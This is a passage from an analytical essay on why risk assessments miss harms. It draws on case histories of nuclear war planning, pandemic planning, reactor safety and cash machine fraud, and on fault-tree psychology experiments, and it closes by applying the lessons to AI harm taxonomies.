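Zimmerman's point weakens Eden's example more than the general argument, because the reach of heat grows faster than the reach of blast as bombs get bigger. If the burst height is scaled as above, the distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield. The intensity of heat falls with the square of the distance, so in perfectly clear air its reach grows with the square root of the yield. A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima would therefore spread the same blast over about 7 times the area,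 and the same heat over up to 20 times the area. Zimmerman accepts this pattern and regards weapons much above 100 kilotons as mainly incendiary. Many US warheads were around 300 kilotons.

The two sides disagree even about Hiroshima. Zimmerman says the survey's maps show that blast destroyed a far larger area than fire, while Frankel and colleagues say fire damage extended well beyond the area damaged by blast. They may be using different thresholds for blast damage.

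The planners' better defence is that they could not predict fire damage reliably enough to count on it. Frankel and colleagues, who write from the perspective of the weapons-effects community, report that the military spent years trying to develop a tool for predicting fire and judged every attempt a failure. They add that planners had a reason to want such a tool, because including fire damage would have raised each weapon's estimated effectiveness.

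Suppose, in an invented example, that a planner needs a 90% chance of destroying a factory, and the blast from one bomb gives 70%. Two bombs give 91% if their chances of failure are independent. If fire would also destroy the factory in 70% of the cases where blast failed, one bomb would be enough. But if the true figure for fire might be as low as 20%, one bomb could give only 76%, so it is safer for the planner to leave fire out of the estimate and order two.

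Leaving out fire is a bad choice for estimating how many people would die, because it sets deaths from fire at zero, and in this example it also doubles the number of bombs. Frankel and colleagues similarly think that fire is too hard to predict for a particular target, but that analysts could still make a statistically meaningful estimate of its contribution to the overall destruction. The planners' scope was defensible for their question, but it became a problem when presidents and other officials used the same figures to judge what a war would do.

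Hiring fire experts might not have changed the plans. The opposition to Brode came partly from a separate research community, which modelled how fire spreads and concluded that nobody could predict firestorms. Eden was persuaded by Brode and Postol, and says that the book treats their physics as settled although the dispute was still going on. If Brode and Postol were wrong, the planners' decision to leave out fire damage looks much more reasonable.

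### From dust to smoke

Defense Department scientists studied the particles that nuclear explosions lift into the air. They wanted to know whether debris from one warhead would destroy the next, where fallout would land, and whether dust would damage bomber engines. Frankel and colleagues say the particles' effect on the climate surprised the department in the 1980s.

In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences published *Long-Term Worldwide Effects of Multiple Nuclear-Weapons Detonations*, a civilian study with a broader scope. Its committee considered a war of about 10,000 megatons and looked at fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They estimated that nitrogen oxides from the fireballs could destroy 30% to 70% of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. They expected the dust to cool the climate only slightly, though they did not rule out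 a more dramatic change. They made no comparable estimate for the smoke from burning cities.

Ozone had itself been added to the list because of concerns raised outside the weapons community. In the early 1970s, opponents of a planned American supersonic airliner argued that its exhaust would damage the ozone layer, and scientists then realised that nuclear fireballs produce the same gases. Defense Department scientists had not considered the problem before.

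Smoke entered the estimates in a similar way. The environmental journal *Ambio* was preparing a special issue on nuclear war and asked Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, to write about the atmosphere. Crutzen had studied the nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone and, more recently, the gases released when people burn forests and grassland. He and John Birks, another chemist, estimated how much smoke would rise from burning forests, cities and oil and gas fields. They concluded in their 1982 article that the smoke could block much of the sunlight over large parts of the Northern Hemisphere for weeks.

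In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how smoke from a nuclear war would affect temperatures. Members of the group had already modelled dust storms on Mars, volcanic eruptions and the dust from the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs, so they could calculate how a layer of particles cools a planet. In their main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures over land fell far below freezing and stayed there for months, an effect they called nuclear winter. Even a 100-megaton attack could cause severe cooling if it was aimed at cities, because the result depended more on how much burned than on the total explosive force.

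Crutzen and Birks had to add fires as a source of particles, because no refinement of the 1975 dust estimates would have revealed them. It helped that one of the two had just been studying fires.

### How the smoke estimates have fared

Critics soon found weaknesses in the 1983 model. Frankel and colleagues note that it ignored clouds, treated the removal of smoke by rain crudely, and made doubtful assumptions about how much fuel a city contains and how high the smoke would rise. Changing only the fuel estimate to another plausible figure could make the effects much milder. The original group moved to three-dimensional models and got broadly similar results, while other climate scientists found less cooling and spoke of a nuclear "autumn". Arsenals shrank after the Cold War, which made the 5,000-megaton scenario less relevant, and the Defense Department lost interest.

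The argument resumed over smaller wars. Several scientists, including some of the 1983 group, calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 explosions of 15 kilotons each could still disturb the climate worldwide. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires in such a war and found that too little soot would rise high enough to have that effect. Supporters of the larger estimates replied that the team had assumed too little fuel.

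In 2021, Congress asked for a new assessment of the "non-fallout atmospheric effects" of wars ranging from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers (quoted in Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, published in June 2025, divides the problem into six stages: the weapons used and their effects, fires and emissions, the rise and spread of the smoke, changes to the climate and other physical systems, damage to ecosystems, and effects on society and the economy. A multidisciplinary committee prepared the report with funding from the government agency that maintains US warheads.

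The National Academies found relatively greater uncertainty about fires and their emissions, and about the effects on ecosystems and society. Fire is uncertain partly because it is complicated, and probably also because the military spent decades studying blast much more than fire. The National Academies recommend that federal agencies support projects in which different groups run their models on the same problems and compare the results. They also urge researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

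The 2025 study openly leaves out radioactive fallout, which the 1975 study had included.

### What a case history can show about causes

The documents rule out the explanation that fire was neglected because nobody had thought of it. RAND analysts, a presidential adviser and the head of the navy had all raised it by 1960. It is much harder to tell how far the planners' training and routines were responsible, because secrecy, rivalry between the services and the difficulty of predicting fire would also have kept it out of the plans.

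Hindsight makes the planners look worse. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told how an event turned out rated that outcome as more likely than others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Readers who have heard of Brode's model may likewise overestimate how obvious the answer was in 1961, when planners had one failed study and no working method. Brode has said that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958, but he made that judgement decades later, and he was the person who eventually built the model.

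No war has tested the predictions of nuclear winter, so the charge that the 1975 committee missed a catastrophe depends on models that scientists still dispute. A safer criticism is that the committee missed a mechanism that deserved an estimate.

The choice of cases is a separate problem. If 80 of 100 organisations have rigid routines, and 10 of the 100 suffer a famous failure for unrelated reasons, about 8 of those 10 will have rigid routines. A historian who studies only the failures will find rigidity in most of them and may take it for the cause. Eden compares the fire case with others, including the *Titanic*, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and Weick notes that the comparison also includes buildings that don't collapse. But most of the named examples are failures, and testing the theory would require many more organisations that had rigid routines and missed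 nothing important.

Unlike the smoke case, the ozone scare is seldom described as a case of neglected harm. Outsiders added a category that the military had overlooked, as they later did with smoke. But studies of past nuclear tests in 1973 and 1976 found no significant effect on ozone, and official concern faded as arsenals shrank. A small group of researchers still thinks the danger is serious.

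The smoke case also gives only partial support to the idea that assessors' disciplines determine what they notice. Crutzen was an atmospheric chemist, but atmospheric scientists had also contributed to the 1975 study. Crutzen differed from them in having recently worked on burning vegetation, and an organisation recruiting by discipline alone could easily have hired an atmospheric scientist without that experience.

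Government files may hold better evidence about why fire was left out of the estimates. Burr reported in 2004 that records of the decision to stop Brode's research were still classified. Eden had to rely partly on interviews, and Cunningham thinks readers may at times wonder whether her book relies too heavily on a few central participants.

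## Case histories: pandemics, reactors and cash machines

Outsiders have had better access to files and witnesses in three civilian cases than in the case of the nuclear war plans. British officials planned for an influenza pandemic but had no scenario for a coronavirus on the same scale. American engineers identified the kinds of failure that later combined at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but their regulator did little about them. Banks worried about attacks on the cryptography in cash machines while thieves used much simpler methods.

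### One scenario for every pandemic

Before Covid-19, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat produced the UK's national risk assessments. Its officials sorted possible emergencies into groups and wrote one "reasonable worst case scenario" for each group. The scenario had to be severe but plausible, and representative of the consequences planners would face. It also had to be likely enough, and in 2014 and 2016 officials dropped anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

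*Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), examines the scope of the UK's risk assessments for infectious diseases. The assessments had one scenario for pandemic influenza and another for every other emerging disease.

| Year | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Other emerging disease: deaths | Other emerging disease: people ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
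| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the figure for an emerging disease in 2019.

The small scenario came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed nearly 800 people worldwide. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the Department of Health, described an outbreak of this kind as likely but said it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department then based the scenario on SARS alone, which suggested to planners that a new disease other than flu would not spread far enough to cause a pandemic. Hallett calls this a significant error. The experts had pointed out the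 uncertainty, but officials recorded only a single death toll.

The probability estimate had a similar weakness. In 2018, officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that there was a 3% chance of a pandemic in any given year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. All three were influenza, so nobody can use that count to estimate the probability of a kind of pandemic that has not happened yet.

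Flu deserved the most attention. Experts throughout the Western world ranked it first, and Hallett agrees that it is still the greatest risk. Katharine Hammond, who directed the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. They relied on adapting the country's general capabilities to whatever happened. Limited capacity is a reasonable argument against a long list of scenarios, but one extra scenario could have covered a coronavirus.

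### What the flu scenario left out

Officials wrote the flu scenario as if nobody would do anything to slow the disease. They said so in the scenario, and explained that the effect of countermeasures would depend on the virus. For the smaller scenario, they assumed in 2019 that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. Neither scenario combined a huge outbreak with contact tracing, so planners never had to work out how many tests and tracers a huge outbreak would need.

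Because this exclusion was declared, people inside government could dispute it. Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies but inconsistently to prevent them. He raised this twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment discussed prevention, but worried that including it would make the document less agile.

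The scenario contained no countermeasures, so nobody assessed the harm they might do. A government board admitted in April 2022 that this was a significant gap, given that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, testified that he would have been very surprised if a scientific committee had looked into lockdowns between emergencies without a request from a senior politician. The scientists thought that they should advise on protecting life and that elected leaders should weigh the wider consequences. That division of labour is sensible, but no institution advised ministers on the whole problem.

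The assessments also took too little account of poverty and other sources of vulnerability besides age and existing illness. The Cabinet Office did not use its own expertise on protecting vulnerable people.

Several expert committees each covered part of the subject, so some threats could go unexamined even if every committee did its job well. One considered respiratory viruses but did not advise on hypothetical future ones, another considered only diseases that pass between animals and people, and the pathogens committee had no remit to scan for new threats. Wendy Barclay, a virologist who advised the government, told the inquiry that she "had assumed, did not know" whether other groups were discussing related matters.

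Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, which gave readers reason to think the government had prepared for an outbreak. Hallett asked the government for the plan but received only interim documents from two public health agencies. She is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

Hallett calls the missing coronavirus scenario a "fundamental error" by the department and the Secretariat, because SARS and MERS, a related disease that appeared in 2012, had made another coronavirus outbreak at pandemic scale foreseeable. She rejects the claim by several departments and witnesses that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. She is persuasive, since the pathogens committee had put its doubts in writing seven years earlier. However, officials already expected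 up to 820,000 deaths from flu and made little preparation to prevent them. If they had written a coronavirus scenario in the same way, with no countermeasures, they might have ended up with much the same plans.

Many witnesses, including Whitty and the former prime minister David Cameron, blamed groupthink. Two rejected this explanation, and Hallett notes that the word only describes an outcome. The documents support more specific causes, such as the rule of one scenario per risk and the narrow remits of the committees. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, had also warned officials in 2010 that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. The Secretariat did not commission an outside review of the whole assessment until January 2021. The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out that review and recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. The 2022 assessment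 includes more general pandemic scenarios.

### A reactor risk that was on the list

The US Reactor Safety Study listed the most important elements of the next major accident, though critics attacked it because no list of accidents can be complete. The Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study in 1972. Nobody had tried anything like it, and one of the Commission's technical advisers wondered whether they dared to, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. About 60 people worked on it for three years, and it cost about $4 million. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result, also known as WASH-1400.

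Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human actions that could cause it. Analysts then multiply the probabilities along each path. In an invented example, a reactor has a small leak once in 100 years, and its emergency cooling fails in one leak out of 1,000, which gives a meltdown once in 100,000 years. If operators also mistakenly turn off the cooling in one leak out of 50, the figure becomes about once in 5,000 years, so an analyst who left out the operators would miss nearly all of the risk.

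The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes much of the study's scope. The team considered only water-cooled reactors, and explained that other types would not produce much American electricity in that decade. They examined leaks of cooling water and "transients", a broad term for disturbances that require operators to shut the reactor down. They put the average person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, but this figure counted only deaths soon after the accident. The team discussed cancers, genetic damage and thyroid disease separately, and left them out of the charts comparing reactors with hurricanes and plane crashes.

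Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disputed the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members, chosen for technical expertise, held a wide range of views on nuclear safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group approved of the method and recommended using it more widely. The members could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the calculations understated the uncertainty.

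Reactors had not run long enough to test the estimates well. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and American reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. If the true figure had been 1 in 1,000, the chance of no melt in that time would still have been 82%. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the electricity industry's research institute, nevertheless argues that the estimates were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

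Lewis and colleagues doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed. In March 1975, a worker using a candle had started a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled much of its emergency cooling. The operators improvised and kept the reactor safe, which Lewis and colleagues took as evidence that the study had ignored people's ability to adapt. Better treatment of human behaviour could therefore have raised or lowered the risk estimate.

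Most important for this question, Lewis and colleagues noted that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect the study's finding that transients, small leaks and human error were important contributors to the overall risk.

All three occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania less than seven months later, on 28 March 1979. The transient was a fault in the water supply to the steam generators, which shut the reactor down. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Confusing instruments led the operators to misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

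Rasmussen's team had not predicted this exact accident. They had analysed two plants in detail, neither from the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor. But engineers also had a more specific warning from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from that same manufacturer. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor survived because it was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged colleagues to send operators clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

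Regulators neglected small leaks partly because they had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. They reasoned that a plant able to survive this could survive smaller leaks. A large break drains a reactor so quickly that automatic systems handle most of the response, while a small leak can go on for hours and gives operators time to make mistakes. British officials made a similar assumption when they let influenza represent all pandemics. Both groups used one severe event to stand for a whole class and had trouble with an event that needed a different response.

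The dispute over the study's numbers probably made its useful findings easier to ignore. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also told staff to use the method carefully. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history of the episode, quotes a senior official who recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". The NRC took up the method again after the accident.

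### One reactor at a time

Engineers who followed Rasmussen usually calculated the risk from a single reactor for each year it operated. They tended to assume that any neighbouring reactors were running safely, and that the site's staff, pumps and power supplies were available for that one.

Suppose two reactors stand side by side and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a given year. If their accidents are unrelated, the probability that both melt down in the same year is 1 in 100 million. But if a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from floods that would destroy both, that probability rises to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher. An analyst who assesses either reactor alone gets 1 in 10,000 either way and has no reason to notice the increase.

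At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the tsunami of March 2011 knocked out power to several reactors at once, and three melted down. Damage at one reactor also made the accidents at others worse. An explosion at the first reactor damaged cables and hoses that workers had just laid to save the second. Hydrogen from the third flowed through shared pipes into the fourth reactor's building, which also exploded, although that reactor had no fuel in it.

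Analysts already knew how to study accidents involving more than one reactor. A 1983 assessment of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had covered accidents at two reactors together, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the Reactor Safety Study for its treatment of failures with a common cause. But regulators mostly set their targets per reactor, so operators had little reason to pay for the more complicated calculation. Assessments left out these accidents because they measured risk per reactor, and an analyst of any background who used that unit would probably have left them out too.

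### How thieves robbed cash machines

In the early 1990s, British bank customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", which appeared on their statements but which they had not made. The banks replied that their systems were secure, so the customers must be lying, mistaken or the victims of their own relatives. Some 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million, according to *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015). Ross Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, was an expert witness. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature on fraud.

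A typical cash machine system encrypted the customer's account number with a secret key and took four digits of the result as the PIN. Anyone who learned the key could work out the PIN for any card, so designers put most of their effort into keeping the key secret. In their threat model, criminals had the skills of a government intelligence agency and bank staff used the equipment properly.

Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, found that thieves rarely needed such skills. A bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. Two men in Winchester watched people type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts, which showed the full account number, and copied the numbers onto blank cards. One bank printed a test code in its branch manual that made one type of machine pay out ten banknotes, and a wave of thefts followed three years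 later. Another bank abolished the rule that two people must jointly control cards and PINs, and its losses rose tenfold.

Anderson also describes many technical weaknesses in the encryption products, including the ones that most worried the industry. Only two of these had led to losses, and he thinks both could just as easily count as implementation errors.

Thieves probably left the ciphers alone partly because mathematicians had made them strong, but some banks used weak ciphers and seem to have lost little through them. One network with more than forty member banks merely added a constant to each block of data, and nobody protested for five years. Criminals had easier ways to steal, so better ciphers would have prevented little of the fraud that Anderson found.

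His evidence has limits. He worked for the customers' side, withheld the banks' names for legal reasons and had no random sample of frauds. Thieves who look over a customer's shoulder may also be easier to catch than those who break a cipher. Still, his view had support from a senior scientist at the US National Security Agency (NSA), who said at a 1993 workshop that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation. The agency had teams studying such threats, but their findings were classified.

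### Was mathematical training to blame?

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, writes that Anderson traced the mistake to who the evaluators were, and that mathematical training directs attention to mathematical attacks. Anderson's 1993 paper does not make that argument, though it is plausible. He blames the industry for importing experts from government, along with a military emphasis on secrecy. He also blames equipment makers for overestimating their customers, and a lack of public information about failures. Anderson was himself drawn to mathematics early, and recalls in an interview reproduced by Lives Retold that a library book made him determined to become a mathematician. His access to victims, criminals and former bank staff, together with his earlier work on banking equipment, probably set him apart in 1992.

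The banks could have learned from their customers' complaints, but they explained them away. They argued that a computer fault would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country. Most took place near the customer's home or work, so they concluded that customers had been careless with their cards. But a dishonest clerk at the local branch would produce the same pattern. Since the banks had ruled out theft by staff, they took every such theft as further evidence that their systems were secure.

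In June 1992 a Treasury minister said there were no more than two errors a day among some three million cash machine transactions, or 1 in 1.5 million. Pressure from the lawsuit pushed that figure up to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000 and then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, or about 300 a day.

American banks had a stronger incentive to find out, because federal rules made them refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. False claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year, and Anderson thinks the rules encouraged banks to invest in better security, such as cameras. The comparison suggests that liability can change what assessors look for even if their training stays the same, though the two countries' banks also differed in other ways.

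### Who had the missing knowledge

In all of these cases, somebody had the relevant knowledge before the harm became impossible to ignore.

| Omission | Who knew | Why it had little effect | What brought it in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronavirus pandemic | Virologists and the pathogens committee, in general terms | One scenario per risk and narrow committee remits | Covid-19 and an outside review |
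| Small leaks and operator error | Rasmussen's team and engineers at a manufacturer | Regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks | Three Mile Island |
| Accidents at several reactors | Some risk analysts by 1983 | Targets applied to one reactor at a time | Fukushima |
| Simple cash machine fraud | Thieves, victims, some bank staff and the NSA | Secrecy and disbelief of customers | A lawsuit and press reports |

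Adding another profession to the team would have helped most in the cash machine case. A fraud investigator or an experienced branch clerk could have named several of the thefts in an afternoon. The pathogens committee already had the right specialists, but they needed a broader question and a way to keep their doubts in the final document. Economists could have estimated the cost of a lockdown, but only if officials had first decided to consider one. In the Three Mile Island case, the category was already on the list, so the NRC needed someone with the authority to change its priorities.

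The cases also differ in how quickly assessors could have discovered their mistake. With about 300 faulty transactions a day, a bank that properly investigated a few dozen complaints would soon have found dishonest staff and copied cards. Officials preparing for a pandemic may wait decades for one, and reactor operators had no core melts to learn from. They had to rely on near misses such as Davis-Besse, or on written scenarios for events that had never happened.

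## Experiments on noticing what a risk list omits

Presidents who read the nuclear damage estimates and ministers who read the pandemic scenarios relied on lists that other people had drawn up. Psychologists have tested whether readers notice when a large part of such a list is missing. Readers allowed far too little for what was missing, even when they knew the subject well and the list ended with an entry for everything else.

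### A car that won't start

The experiments used fault trees like those in the Reactor Safety Study, with a branch for each main kind of cause and more specific faults below it. Where any one cause is enough to produce the failure, analysts join the branches with an "or" gate. If the causes are independent, the probability of failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an old car has a flat battery on 1% of mornings, a fuel problem on 2% and a faulty starter on 3%. It will fail to start on 5.9% of mornings, but an analyst who forgets the starter would estimate 3.0%.

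Engineers base serious decisions on such figures. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further numerical risk analysis. NASA relied instead on failure mode and effects analysis and other qualitative methods until it reconsidered after the Challenger accident in 1986.

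In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh entry called "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the six branches and the same final entry.

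Two years later, the same researchers reprinted the instructions and average answers in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The instructions warned participants that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Participants then had to divide 100 delayed trips among the listed categories, with the share of any missing category belonging under "all other".

| Group (number of people) | Battery | Fuel | Engine | Starting | Ignition | Mischief | All other | What "all other" should have received |
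| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, full tree (93) | 26.4% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 19.5% | 14.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% | |
| Students, three branches missing (29) | 43.2% | 30.9% | 11.6% | | | | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, the other three missing (26) | | | | 35.7% | 34.3% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree (13) | 41.0% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 10.8% | 24.8% | 2.5% | 6.0% | |
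| Mechanics, three branches missing (16) | 48.3% | about 23% | 7.3% | | | | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Twenty-nine students saw a tree with no branches for starting, ignition or mischief. Students with the full tree gave those three causes 19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1%, or 39.0% in total, and gave "all other" 7.8%. The 29 students should therefore have given "all other" 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%. They assigned the remaining 32.8 percentage points to the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

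The "should" here is based on other students' answers, because the researchers did not compare any answers with repair records. The experiment therefore measures whether people are consistent, and the students who saw the full tree may also have been wrong about cars.

In a second study the researchers got the same result and also asked how likely the car was to fail to start from any cause. People with a pruned tree thought this less likely than people with the full tree did, so shortening the list made the car seem more reliable. This error matters more for risk assessment than the misplaced percentages do, because a reader who only blames the battery for ignition failures still has the right idea of how often cars break down. The error is close to the one in the fourth premise of the argument about training, that good results on a list make the list look adequate.

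### Experienced mechanics

The mechanics in the table had worked on cars for about 15 years on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, but the study's figures suggest they did somewhat better. With the pruned tree, the mechanics gave "all other" 49% of what it should have received, while the students gave it 30%. There were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so this difference could easily be chance.

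Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, later found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still did not adjust completely for the missing branches. An organisation can therefore expect an expert to review its list of risks better than a layperson would, but the list may be incomplete even if the expert finds nothing missing.

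Experts can also be too sure of what they know. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one shared mistake could explain much of the result.

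### Why "all other" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for how people judge a fault tree with missing branches. The availability explanation is that people judge a cause by how easily they can think of examples, and a missing branch brings none to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that people do think of the missing causes but file them under a branch that is still there, such as a bad ignition coil under "engine". The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To distinguish these explanations, they varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed which causes people could produce.

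The students' averages from 1978 look more like forgetting than refiling. In the full tree, battery, fuel, engine and "all other" together received 61.1%. If the students had forgotten everything else and scaled these four up to 100%, they would have given 43.2%, 31.6%, 12.4% and 12.8%. The students with the pruned tree gave 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%. Refiling should have raised some categories proportionally more than others, since a faulty starter has more to do with the battery than with the fuel. The match is worse for the other pruned tree, and much worse for the mechanics, who more than tripled "all other" and more than doubled fuel. Perhaps the mechanics remembered more of the missing causes and refiled some of them.

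Credibility is hard to dismiss as an explanation, because the 1978 instructions described the listed branches as "major deficiencies". A student could reasonably conclude that anything left for "all other" was minor. People who read a risk assessment from a respected laboratory or ministry are in much the same position, and trusting the assessors is often sensible.

The right remedy depends on why readers miss the omissions. Clearer definitions of the branches should help if readers find them ambiguous, and an honest account of how the assessors made their list should help if readers trust it too much. Neither would help much if readers cannot think of the missing causes.

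### Adding branches before estimating

In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found that managers in the hospitality industry also neglected missing branches. To address availability, they had the managers add their own causes to the tree before estimating anything, which helped somewhat. In the car experiment, a student who added "ignition" would have had to give it a number, so its points could no longer have gone to the battery.

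But people can only add what they remember, and they remember dramatic events more easily. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. They put homicide at 5,582 deaths and diabetes at 1,476; the true figures were 18,860 and 38,950. The researchers also checked an Oregon newspaper in alternate months over a year and found reports of 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes. The coverage may not have caused the error, since newspapers may partly follow their readers' interests. But a team that extends a list of AI harms from memory could make a similar error, listing many spectacular attacks and few harms that affect one person at a time.

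Ofir's second experiment examined whether people judge by the causes they recall or by how easy the recall feels. If they rely on ease, asking for a long list could backfire, because someone who struggles to name a tenth cause may decide that there are hardly any left.

Prompts about mechanisms might help people identify more risks than memory alone. Slovic and colleagues list common ways in which experts overlook a route to disaster, including human error, slow cumulative effects, and failure to see how a system works as a whole. For example, the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. The list also includes how people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, and average yearly losses end up larger. Slovic and colleagues drew the list from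 past failures and did not test it as a checklist.

### One branch or two

Fischhoff and colleagues also changed how the tree divided its causes. Adding detail within the branches made little difference, but when they split one branch into two, people judged its causes more important in total.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory of such effects, called support theory, in 1994. It treats a probability judgement as a comparison between the evidence that comes to mind for one possibility, s(A), and the evidence for its alternative, s(B):

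P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People find at least as much evidence for a possibility A when they consider its two parts separately, so its support, s(A), is no greater than s(A₁) + s(A₂). If "electrical faults" has a support of 4 and everything else has 6, electrical faults get 40%. If people consider "battery" and "ignition" separately and each has a support of 3, their total rises to 50%. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013) describes the usual finding that the total keeps growing as people divide the possibility more finely.

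*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) shows how random errors in recall could produce this effect without forgetting. Suppose people recall past breakdowns and, with probability *d*, misclassify each one as inside or outside a category. Their average estimate for a category with true share *p* is then (1 − 2d)p + d. If *d* is 5%, they estimate a 40% category at 41%. If they judge it as four categories of 10% each, they estimate each at 14%, for a total of 56%. The model also correctly predicts that average estimates add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities.

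Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich proposed in 2003 that people start by giving every alternative they are considering an equal probability and then adjust. For instance, a person might start at one in seven when asked which day next week will be the hottest, but at one in two when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than all the other days. This "ignorance prior" would explain why splitting a branch raises its total, but it can't easily explain why people neglected "all other". The pruned trees had four entries, so people would have started at 25% for each. Anything they remembered about the missing causes should then have raised their estimate for "all other", but all three groups gave it less than 25%.

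Whichever account is right, the way a taxonomy divides harms into rows could change how much attention each harm gets. Suppose a developer lists biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in four rows and psychological harm in one. A manager who starts by dividing the testing budget equally among the rows will at first give weapons 80% of it. If the list has one row for weapons and separate rows for dependence, delusions, self-harm and eating disorders, psychological harm gets the 80%, though both lists cover the same harms. Specialists probably divide their own field more finely than other fields because they know more of its distinctions, so a team's expertise could skew the budget even when no category is missing.

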